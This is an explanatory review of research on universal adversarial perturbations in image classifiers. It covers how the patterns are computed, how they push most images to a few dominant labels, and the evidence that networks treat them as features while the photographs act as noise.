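# Universal adversarial perturbations as features: dominant labels, class textures and the link to non-robust features

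## What is a universal perturbation, and what would it mean for one to be a feature?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that, when added to photographs, changes the label an image classifier gives to most of them. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "sea lion" or "balloon". Tiny, carefully computed changes to a picture can make such a network mislabel it, a discovery that Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) date to 2013 in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. Each of those early changes was computed for one picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, then found that one fixed pattern could make a network mislabel most of a set of 50,000 photographs.

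When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added one pattern to pictures of a joystick, a balloon, a flagpole and several other objects, the network's new labels were mostly dog breeds, although the procedure did not target dogs. Findings like this led some researchers to treat the pattern as a feature, something the network responds to much as it responds to a dog, rather than as noise that spoils the picture. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "feature" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

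Most of the central experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and concern convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the picture. Researchers still study universal perturbations, but *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) points to recent work on the limits of using patterns designed around convolutional networks against vision transformers, a newer design. The numbers below describe the networks tested and may not apply to current ones.

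### The definition and the budget

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers x, with a value between 0 and 255 for the red, green and blue of each pixel. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the experiments, has 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it outputs 1,000 logits. The predicted label, written k(x), is the class with the highest logit. A last step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities without changing their order. A perturbation can change the label by lowering the logit of the current class or raising the logit of another class.

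A universal perturbation is a list of numbers v, as long as the image, that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition caps the pattern's size at a norm budget ε. In the second, x is a picture drawn at random from a population, here natural photographs, and δ is the share of pictures that may keep their label. *BackWeak* (2025) still uses essentially this definition. The definition doesn't specify how large the share of changed labels must be for a pattern to count as universal, and Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) say explicitly in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that there is no natural cutoff.

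The usual budget is 10 in the maximum norm, so no pixel value may change by more than 10 out of 255, or about 4% of the range. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write the same budget as 10/255. Some experiments instead use the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), with a budget of 2,000. An average ImageNet picture has a Euclidean norm of about 50,000, so this budget is also about 4%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose both values to keep the pattern "quasi-imperceptible", a term Akhtar and colleagues reserve for perturbations that slightly impair the picture, rather than changes nobody can see.

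An image-specific perturbation, which only has to change the prediction on one picture, can be much smaller. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) estimated the smallest sufficient perturbation for each picture and got averages of 0.27% of the image's norm on the CaffeNet network and 0.19% on GoogLeNet. The universal budget is about 15 to 20 times larger. That ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because the 2016 algorithm for universal perturbations looks for any pattern that works within the budget, not the smallest one. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) report that image-specific perturbations of size 2 in the maximum norm, compared with 10 for universal ones, are often enough to degrade an ordinary ImageNet classifier considerably.

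Park and colleagues describe universality as the constraint that the same v has to work for every input. An image-specific perturbation can exploit any incidental detail of its image, down to the exact position of an edge, but a universal one can't depend on the details of a particular image. This is a large part of why researchers suspect that universal perturbations contain something the network recognises independently of the image.

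A perturbation's size alone does not explain its effect. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, added random noise with the same maximum of 10 to ImageNet pictures and counted how many labels changed on six networks. Their counts appear here beside those for universal perturbations of the same size.

| Network | Labels changed by random noise: Mopuri and colleagues | Labels changed by a universal perturbation: Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
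|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 93.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 84.0% |

The comparison comes out much the same in the Euclidean norm. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of norm 2,000 changed 85% of labels, while random vectors of the same norm changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random direction would need a norm of about 20,000, ten times the budget, to change the label of a typical picture. They also tried less arbitrary substitutes on CaffeNet: an image-specific perturbation taken from one randomly picked photograph, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average ImageNet picture. All of these changed far fewer labels at comparable norms. The effect therefore depends on the structure of v, though that structure is not unique. Running the algorithm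 on the same training pictures in five different orders gave five nearly orthogonal patterns for GoogLeNet, all within the budget and all effective.

### Targets and success rates

Universal perturbations can be targeted or untargeted. For a targeted one, the researcher picks a label, such as "sea lion", and looks for a pattern that moves as many pictures as possible to that label. For an untargeted one, any change of label will do, but these patterns still tend to move many pictures to the same few labels.

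The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. It doesn't depend on the true label, which Mopuri and colleagues consider an advantage because the aim is to measure the perturbation's effect, not the network's original accuracy. Akhtar and colleagues instead define the fooling rate as the percentage of perturbed images that the network misclassifies. The difference matters for older networks such as CaffeNet, which mislabelled 42.6% of ImageNet test images with no perturbation. A blank pattern would therefore score 42.6% on the second definition and zero on the first.

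The targeted success rate is the share of pictures that receive the chosen label, which makes it a stricter measure than the fooling rate. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), a "sea lion" pattern for VGG-16 had a fooling rate of 93.5% and a targeted success rate of 82.8%, so most of the pictures whose label changed were labelled "sea lion". For AlexNet, an older network, the rates were 90.5% and 49.4%, so about four pictures in ten changed to some other label. The baseline for targeted success depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, about one picture in a thousand gets any given label by chance. Park and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, where chance is 10%.

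### Two ways to compute the pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build v up picture by picture. Their algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of training pictures, 10,000 in the main experiments. It skips any picture whose label the current v already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra step that carries the perturbed picture to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the logits of the current class and a rival are equal), adds this step to v, and trims the sum back to the budget. It repeats these passes until the fooling rate on the training pictures is high enough. DeepFool, a 2015 method for single images, computes the extra step. It treats the logits as linear functions of the pixels around the current point. Under that approximation, the distance to the boundary with each rival class is the gap between the two logits divided by the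 norm of the difference between their gradients. DeepFool steps towards the closest boundary, recomputes the approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Nobody chooses a target label, so the class each picture moves into depends on the geometry around it.

The other method trains v roughly as one would train a network, but keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of pictures, adds v to all of them, and computes the average loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from a given label. It then shifts v along the gradient of this loss and trims v to the budget. For an untargeted pattern the shift raises the loss on the original labels, and for a targeted one it lowers the loss on the chosen label. Shafahi and colleagues capped the loss on each picture, because otherwise a very large loss on one picture could dominate the average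 while the others kept their labels. They obtained patterns 13 times faster than the DeepFool-based method. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 32 pictures, 1,000 steps, and a loss whose gradient acts only on the target's logit. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports fooling rates on VGG-16 of 78.3% for the DeepFool-based method and 94.3% for a gradient method. A fooling rate therefore depends on both the network and the algorithm, and a low one may only mean that the search was weak.

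### Three senses of "feature"

Roughly one fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier relied on different cues for the label "horse". Sometimes it detected a horse and rider, sometimes wooden hurdles, and sometimes just the source tag on the photograph. In the cases where it relied on the tag, the classifier failed when the tag was removed.

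The tag is a feature of horses in two senses of the word but not in a third. It is a pattern that moves the network's output towards a class, in this case "horse". It is also a pattern that predicts the true label, at least within this collection, because a tagged picture is more likely than an untagged one to show a horse. That link would be gone in someone's holiday photographs. The tag is not a pattern that people recognise as belonging to the class, because they see nothing horse-like in it.

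Papers on universal perturbations use all of these senses, often without specifying which. When Zhang and colleagues claim that universal perturbations are features, they mean patterns the network recognizes as a class. They treat the full set of logits as the network's response to the features in its input. Measuring this response requires only the trained network and the pattern, even if nothing like the pattern ever occurs in a real photograph.

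*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studies patterns that predict true labels. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and calls the feature useful if that number correlates with the true label. Furriness could be a useful feature, and so could a texture that nobody can name, because training only for accuracy doesn't favour ears or a tail over any other equally predictive property. The paper calls a useful feature non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner reviews evidence that networks may detect features that are predictively useful but inscrutable to humans.

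Patterns that people recognise are the most familiar features, but probably the least reliable guide to what a network does. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were reluctant to define features as properties humans can understand, because a network might pick up important structure that nobody understands yet. They were also reluctant to use "any function of the input", which would make a mixture such as "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat" or "car". They tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Researchers have not agreed on a definition since. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in a network's internal activity and components of circuits among the things now called features. These are all parts of the model,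 whereas a universal perturbation is a pattern in the input.

In practice as well as in principle, a perturbation can be more of a feature in one sense and less of one in another. Park and colleagues found that their targeted universal perturbations, when magnified, look more like the target class than image-specific perturbations do, but carry less of the signal that helps a network predict true labels. Judging these perturbations by eye would therefore give the wrong idea of which kind carries more of that signal.

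The evidence therefore has to be judged separately for each sense of "feature". A high targeted success rate for "sea lion" is good evidence that the network treats the pattern as a sea lion when it is added to most pictures. It doesn't show whether photographs of real sea lions contain anything like the pattern. Testing that requires checking whether the pattern helps to predict the labels of unperturbed pictures, for instance by training a new network on data in which only the perturbation is linked to the label. A sea lion shape in the magnified pattern also doesn't show that the shape changes the logits, because the network might be responding to a texture elsewhere in the pattern.

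## How strongly do universal perturbations push images toward a few labels?

The dog breeds that replaced the joystick and the balloon were part of a wider pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added one universal perturbation to the whole ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs per class, and checked which labels GoogLeNet gave the images in each class. They drew the results as a graph with a point for every label and an arrow from label i to label j if GoogLeNet classified most images of class i as j.

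The GoogLeNet graph split into separate clusters, and within each cluster most of the arrows pointed to a single label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called these the dominant labels, although nobody had chosen them as targets. An arrow is drawn only when a majority of a class's images move to the same label, so a perturbation that scattered each class over many wrong labels would have left the graph almost empty. One that moved each class to a close lookalike would have produced arrows between similar classes, such as two kinds of terrier or two kinds of truck.

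The graph shows each class's most common wrong label, but an arrow looks the same whether 26 of the class's 50 images moved to that label or all 50 did. Counting how many of the 50,000 images end up at a dominant label requires a different measure.

### Measuring dominance

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, define dominance with two probabilities. In the notation used above, where k(x) is the predicted label and v the perturbation, they are:

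t(i, j) = P( k(x + v) = j, given that k(x) = i )

p(j) = P( k(x + v) = j, given that k(x) ≠ j )

Label j is an attractor for class i if the share of class i that moves to j reaches a threshold α. It is dominant if the share of all inputs outside j that move to j reaches a threshold β. Both thresholds must exceed 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of classes, because each wrong label would get that share if the inputs spread evenly. Vadillo and colleagues set both to at least one third. With 1,000 classes, that is more than 300 times the even share, and at most three labels can reach it at once. They also give a version closer to the label graph, which counts classes instead of inputs and calls a label dominant if it attracts at least a third of the other classes.

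In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) use a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no threshold. Their dominance ratio is the percentage of perturbed images that receive one of the k most frequent labels, so for k = 1 it is the share of the top label. They measured it on six convolutional networks and three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. The perturbations were untargeted and within the usual budget. The loss, which used no labels, made the network's last-layer activity on a perturbed image as different as possible from its activity on the clean image.

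| Network | Fooling rate | Top label | Top three labels | Top five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
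| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

Without a perturbation, each label gets about 0.1% of the images, so even the 35% that AlexNet assigned to its top label is a large effect. A high fooling rate does not guarantee that one label dominates. The perturbation changed nearly all of AlexNet's predictions, but only 61% of the images went to its top five labels. ResNet-50 assigned half the images to its top label and over 90% to its top five.

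The dominance ratio counts every image, including those whose label did not change, so the lower figures for the transformers don't necessarily mean that the changed labels were less concentrated. On DeiT-B, about 14% of the images kept their label, a larger share than on VGG-16. Of those that changed, roughly 93% went to the top label, close to the 95% for VGG-16.

GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 shared the top label "brain coral", while the other six networks each had a different one. Ye and colleagues also computed targeted perturbations for VGG-16. The one aimed at "brain coral" sent 93.7% of images to that label, while those aimed at ten other labels sent between 72.7% and 83.7% to the chosen label. The untargeted perturbation sent 93.3% of images to "brain coral", so it was about as effective as the one computed for that purpose.

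### 45,050 images of "brain coral"

A year earlier, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) had found nearly the same thing on VGG-16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. They used a related loss, which pushes the logits for the clean and the perturbed image apart. With their perturbation added, the fooling rate was 97.4%, and the network classified 90.1% of all validation images as "brain coral".

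With the perturbation added, the classifier labeled 45,050 of the 50,000 images "brain coral". About 1,300 images kept their original label, and some 3,700 moved to other labels. Chance would give "brain coral" 50 images, which is also the number of validation photographs in that class, so the perturbed count is about 900 times as high.

Zhang and colleagues ran a control with random noise. The noise changed 42.7% of VGG-16's labels, yet only 50 images came out as "brain coral". It was probably much stronger than the perturbation, since noise within the usual budget changes far fewer of this network's labels. So disturbing the network a great deal isn't enough to produce this label. (The network also gives the perturbation alone the label that dominates, a finding that the next section takes up.)

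### Perturbations designed for variety

How strongly the images concentrate on a few labels also depends on the method that produced the perturbation. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) counted how many labels cover 95% of the predictions on perturbed images. If all 1,000 labels were equally common, the count would be 950. For the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the VGG-F network, it was 173. For the perturbation that Ye and colleagues computed on VGG-16, it is at most three. The networks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone, but "most images go to one label" describes the later gradient-based perturbations much better than the original ones.

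To get more variety, Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator instead of computing a single perturbation. The generator is a second network that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation, so each new draw gives a new pattern. One part of its loss lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label. The other part increases the difference between the classifier's outputs when two different perturbations are added separately to the same image. On VGG-F, the number of labels rose from 173 to 257. The five most frequent were "jigsaw puzzle", "maypole", "otter", "dome" and "electric fan".

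The figure of 257 is weaker evidence against dominance than it looks, because Mopuri and colleagues averaged the label counts over ten generated perturbations. If each perturbation had a different dominant label, the average would still look varied. The second part of the loss rewards this outcome, since it separates the effects of different perturbations without requiring any single one to spread its images across many labels.

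On ResNet-50, raising the weight of the diversity term from 0.1 to 10 increased the number of labels from 253 to 348 but lowered the fooling rate from 89.0% to 76.3%. Some of the extra variety must come from images that the perturbation failed to fool, since they keep their own labels, which are spread over all the classes.

### What happens when the usual labels are barred

Another test of how strong this tendency is is to forbid the dominant labels. Vadillo and colleagues did this with a small convolutional network that sorts one-second recordings into twelve classes: ten spoken commands, such as "left", "up" and "go", plus "silence" and "unknown". They adapted the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to sound and computed ten universal perturbations from 1,200 recordings.

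When no labels were barred, "left" or "unknown" was the most common new label in nine of the ten runs. "Left" led in six, with 59% to 94% of the changed labels, and "unknown" led in three. In two runs, "left" and "unknown" each made up more than a third of the changed labels. In the tenth run, "up" led with 92%.

They then changed the algorithm so that it never steps towards the boundary of "left" and discards any update that puts a recording in that class. "Unknown" dominated nine of ten new runs, accounting for 69% to 97% of the changed labels. When they barred "unknown" as well, "up" dominated seven runs, "right" two and "go" one, and the dominant label's share was always at least 77%. Barring a dominant label therefore led another to take its place.

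Restricting the labels made the perturbations slightly weaker. Vadillo and colleagues report an average fooling rate of 37.9% with no restriction, 34.9% without "left", and 33.8% without both labels. Both drops from the unrestricted rate were statistically significant, but the difference between the two restricted rates was not. The usual dominant labels seem to be somewhat easier to reach than their replacements.

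The shares for speech commands cover only recordings that the network recognised correctly before the perturbation and got wrong after it. With an average fooling rate of 38%, a label that takes 90% of those recordings gets about a third of all the recordings the network first recognised correctly, which is close to the cutoff in the paper's definition. The 90% for "brain coral" on VGG-16, by contrast, is a share of all images.

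### What dominance costs an attacker

A perturbation that pushes inputs towards "left" only makes the network more confident when it is added to a recording of the word "left". In the speech experiments, the fooling rate on recordings from the dominant class was practically zero for most perturbations. Excluding the dominant classes from the calculation raised the average fooling rate of the unrestricted runs from 37.9% to 41.7%.

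The size of this loss depends on the number of classes. If a perturbation sends every input to one label and n classes are equally common, the fooling rate cannot exceed 1 − 1/n. For ImageNet this limit is 99.9%, so a dominant label barely lowers the fooling rate, and the images that resist the perturbation do so for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues computed five perturbations for VGG-16, each of which left the predictions for between 1,282 and 1,438 images unchanged, far more than the 50 images that belong to the dominant class. Any two of the five shared over 1,000 of these resistant images, whereas independent sets of that size would share about 35. The resistant images tended to contain many edges or repeated patterns.

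The ceiling matters a great deal when there are fewer classes. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, attacked seven convolutional architectures that they had adapted to medical images. One task was to sort retinal scans into four equally common categories, where the ceiling is 75%. Across the seven architectures and two ways of limiting the perturbation's size, thirteen of the fourteen fooling rates fell between 68.8% and 74.9%, as expected if nearly every scan went to the same category. The class breakdown for Inception V3 shows most scans going to one disease.

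The chest X-rays had only two labels, "normal" and "pneumonia", in equal numbers. On VGG-16 and VGG-19, the fooling rate was only 49% to 50%, because the perturbation pushed nearly all images to one label and could not change the roughly half that already had it. On the other five architectures, the fooling rate was 68% to 82%. A rate that high is possible only if the perturbation moves many images in each direction between "normal" and "pneumonia", so it did not push nearly all images to one label on these networks.

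Vadillo and colleagues suggest that attackers could build stronger perturbations by preventing dominant classes from appearing. Their restricted runs don't support this yet, since the fooling rates fell. But another label became dominant in those runs, so the suggestion remains untested for the speech network.

### Other data and newer networks

The third task in the study by Hirano and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. Inception V3 gave most perturbed images one of two labels, a precancerous condition called actinic keratosis (grouped with an early skin cancer) or a benign growth called dermatofibroma. Together these labels cover only 137 of the 3,015 test images, while ordinary moles make up two thirds, so a dominant label need not be common in the data. VGG-16 most often assigned a third label, benign keratosis, and for retinal scans the dominant diseases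 also differed between Inception V3 and ResNet-50. Even on one network, the result could change with the type of limit on the perturbation's size. With a cap on the largest pixel change, Inception V3 spread the skin images over four labels instead of two.

A small replication found a milder version of the effect. Waris Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, retrained the last layer of a VGG-11 network on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and computed a perturbation from 1,000 images. The fooling rate reached 56%, short of the intended 80%. Radji's label graph weights each arrow by the number of images that moved. Some labels clearly stand out as destinations, but there are also strong links within groups, such as between cats and dogs. The graph looks more like a mixture of dominant labels and ordinary confusion between similar classes than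 like the separate clusters of the GoogLeNet graph. This was a single student project with a weaker perturbation and far fewer classes, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the milder effect.

This report has less evidence for text. Vadillo and colleagues cite *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, a 2019 paper by Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, as an earlier report of dominant classes, but they don't quote the share of inputs assigned to those classes.

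No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published top-label shares comparable to those in the table above for vision transformers or for CLIP-type models, which match images to written descriptions and so let users supply any list of labels. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) gives fooling rates for perturbations computed on transformers and applied to convolutional networks, but fooling rates don't show which labels the images received.

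The closest recent evidence on CLIP is from *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), in which Huang, Erfani and colleagues computed perturbations that work across many CLIP models. They used a slightly larger budget of 12/255 and a loss that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the clean and perturbed images. Predictions leaned towards cheese-related labels on a food dataset and a scene dataset, and towards an ice warning on a traffic-sign dataset, but they varied on ImageNet and the small-image dataset CIFAR. This suggests that the available labels affect whether one of them dominates, though it doesn't establish how strong the effect is. For transformers, the DeiT figures from 2022 appear to be the most direct measurement so far.

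## Does the network classify the perturbation and treat the image as noise?

VGG16 labels 90.1% of the ImageNet validation images "brain coral" when a universal perturbation is added to them, and it gives the perturbation alone the same label. Ye and colleagues found that all nine of their networks, including the three vision transformers, gave the perturbation alone the label that was most common among the perturbed images. With 1,000 labels available, nine matches out of nine are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The match held even on AlexNet, where the top label covered only 35% of the images.

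The network's output for a perturbed photograph may be mostly a response to the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation in their 2020 paper on the mutual influence of images and perturbations. A workshop version by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, puts it as "UAPs are features while images behave like noise to them". Here "UAP" stands for universal adversarial perturbation, and a "feature" is a pattern the network assigns to a class. The claim reverses the usual description, in which the photograph is the signal and the perturbation is the noise.

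### Comparing three sets of logits

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues run the network three times: on a photograph a, on a perturbation b, and on their sum c = a + b. This gives three lists of logits, L_a, L_b and L_c. If the photograph determines the output, L_c should resemble L_a, and if the perturbation does, it should resemble L_b. The measure of resemblance is the Pearson correlation coefficient:

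r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The covariance, cov, is positive when classes with above-average logits in X also tend to have above-average logits in Y. Dividing it by the standard deviations, σ_X and σ_Y, gives a value between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

Suppose a network has four classes, and its logits are (4, 1, 0, −1) for the photograph, (0, 1, 5, 2) for the perturbation and (1, 1, 6, 0) for the image formed by adding them, called the sum here. Subtracting each list's mean gives (3, 0, −1, −2), (−2, −1, 3, 0) and (−1, −1, 4, −2). For the photograph and the sum, the products of matching entries add up to −3 + 0 − 4 + 4 = −3. Dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths, √14 × √22 ≈ 17.5, gives a correlation of about −0.17. For the perturbation and the sum, the products add up to 15, and the correlation is about 0.85. The perturbation and the sum also both have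 their highest logit in the third class.

The method uses all 1,000 logits, not just the highest one, and Zhang and colleagues consider the concern that most of them might be random. They first checked this by adding two ordinary photographs together. The logits of the sum correlated 0.88 with those of one photograph and 0.19 with those of the other. The linear relationship extended to the low logits, which would not happen if they were random. The network labelled the sum "wood rabbit", the same label it gave the photograph with the higher correlation.

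They then repeated this check with 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on VGG19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. That photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 and the lower one 0.27. In the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a third label, and the averages were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33.

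### Noise, universal perturbations and image-specific ones

The main experiment used one photograph, the VGG19 network and the target class "sea lion". Zhang and colleagues first added Gaussian noise to the photograph, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the logits of the noisy photograph still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean one. That standard deviation is about two and a half times the largest change a universal perturbation is allowed to make to a pixel value.

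The "sea lion" perturbation reversed this pattern. The logits of the sum closely followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. The photograph's logits, plotted against those of the sum, formed the same kind of shapeless cloud as the noise had, which is why images are said to behave like noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the sum's logits more than the photograph did, but by a smaller margin.

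One photograph is weak evidence, but Zhang, Benz and colleagues give results for three more, each on a different network, in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*. In each cell of the table, the first number is the correlation between the photograph's logits and those of the sum, and the second is the correlation between the logits of whatever was added and those of the sum.

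| Added to the photograph | Lorikeet, VGG19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Untargeted universal perturbation | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted universal perturbation | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Untargeted image-specific perturbation | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
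| Targeted image-specific perturbation | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |

The target was "sea lion" for the first two photographs and "fig" for the third. In all three cases, the universal perturbation had the higher correlation, and the network assigned the target a probability of at least 99.99%. With the untargeted perturbations, the network was much less confident, predicting "Yorkshire terrier" at 6%, "chow" at 16% and "bib" at 7%. These perturbations shaped the output as a whole, but no class stood out clearly enough to say that the network recognised it.

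Image-specific perturbations behave differently. When an untargeted one is added to a photograph, the logits of the sum correlate with the photograph's logits about as strongly as when random noise is added, but the label changes. The lorikeet became a macaw, the space shuttle an airliner and the water tower a beacon. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an image-specific perturbation contains no features of its own and forms them only in combination with its image. They acknowledge that such a perturbation breaks their method's assumption that the perturbation and the image are independent, because it is computed for that image.

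These cases also show that a high correlation with the photograph's logits doesn't guarantee that the network keeps the photograph's label. A correlation over 1,000 logits can stay at 0.95 while the top two classes change places.

The targeted perturbations may have the opposite problem, a high correlation that comes mostly from one class. In the four-class example, leaving out the third class changes the perturbation's correlation with the sum from 0.85 to −0.87, and the photograph's from −0.17 to 0.80. One class among 1,000 matters far less unless its logit is far above the others, and the loss for a targeted perturbation is designed to raise the target's logit that far. In the plot for the lorikeet with the "sea lion" perturbation, the logit axis extends to about 150 for the sum and about 20 for the photograph alone. Recomputing the correlations without the target's logit would show how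 much of the 0.95 depends on it.

Some photographs also keep their label after the targeted perturbation is added. In an example from the supplement by Zhang and colleagues, VGG19 still classified a photograph of a pineapple as a pineapple, with at least 99.9% confidence. The photograph's correlation with the sum was 0.85, and the perturbation's was 0.28. The network also predicted "pineapple" when the photograph was combined with one of a jeep, so it seems to respond unusually strongly to the pineapple photograph regardless of what is added.

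### Inside the network and during the search

In their 2021 follow-up on untargeted perturbations, Zhang and colleagues compared rankings instead of correlations. They ranked the classes with the highest logits for the perturbation alone, then those with the highest average logits over all the perturbed validation images. On VGG16 the two rankings matched almost exactly. This makes the single-class problem less worrying, because the rankings also agree below the top class.

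The agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence that images contribute nothing. The validation set contains every class equally often, so averaging the logits over 50,000 images cancels much of what each image adds and leaves what they have in common, including the effect of the perturbation. The rankings could agree well even if each image considerably influenced its own output. The 90.1% share for "brain coral" is better evidence because it comes from counting images one at a time.

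The follow-up also examined the layers before the output. For 100 randomly chosen images, Zhang and colleagues averaged the activity in each channel of a layer (the output of one learned filter across the picture), which gives one list of numbers per layer and input. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is the Pearson formula without subtracting the means. The list for the perturbed image was closer to the clean image's list in the first few layers, but closer to the list for the perturbation alone in most later layers, especially the deepest.

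In a companion analysis of VGG19, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*) report a similarity of about 0.75 between the universal perturbation and the perturbed image in the later layers. For image-specific perturbations, the similarity was around zero in every layer. These results, from 100 images instead of three, support the distinction in the table.

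Random noise provides a useful comparison. When Zhang and colleagues added it to photographs, the similarity between clean and noisy images first fell, reaching its lowest point at the third convolutional layer, and then rose again. The later layers largely filtered the noise out. If photographs really are noise to a universal perturbation, the perturbation should start out weak and become more prominent in later layers, and it does. (How a pattern so faint in the pixels can gain the upper hand is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

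The 2021 follow-up also tracked the similarities while the algorithm was computing the perturbation. As the fooling rate rose, the logits for the perturbed images became more similar to those for the perturbation and less similar to those for the clean images. The loss only pushed the outputs for clean and perturbed images apart and never used the perturbation's own output, so the perturbation became dominant without being optimised for dominance. Zhang and colleagues saw broadly the same behaviour with the data-free perturbations of Mopuri and colleagues, although the similarity was lower in the last few layers.

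### Unrelated photographs as a test of the claim

If images are only background noise to a universal perturbation, it shouldn't matter much which images an attacker uses to compute it, even if they come from outside the network's training data and show none of its classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the 2020 paper by computing targeted perturbations from ImageNet itself, from the object photographs of COCO and PASCAL VOC, and from the scenes of Places365. They then added the perturbations to ImageNet test images. The table gives the targeted success rates, averaged over eight target classes.

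| Images used to compute the perturbation | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| PASCAL VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The proxy images did nearly as well as ImageNet. The largest gap was about seven percentage points, for Places365 on VGG-19, and the gaps on GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were no more than two points. The supplement repeats the experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, with similar results. All three proxy collections did slightly better than the original training data on three of the four networks and slightly worse on the fourth, VGG16. On ResNet-20, for example, they scored 71.0% to 73.2%, compared with 70.3% for the training data.

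The choice of background evidently matters for some targets, though the averages don't show it. For the target "fig" on VGG-19, the success rate was 74.4% with ImageNet images and 76.5% with PASCAL VOC, but 51.6% with COCO and only 24.3% with Places365. For "combination lock" on ResNet-152, it was 54.1% with ImageNet and 40.2% with Places365.

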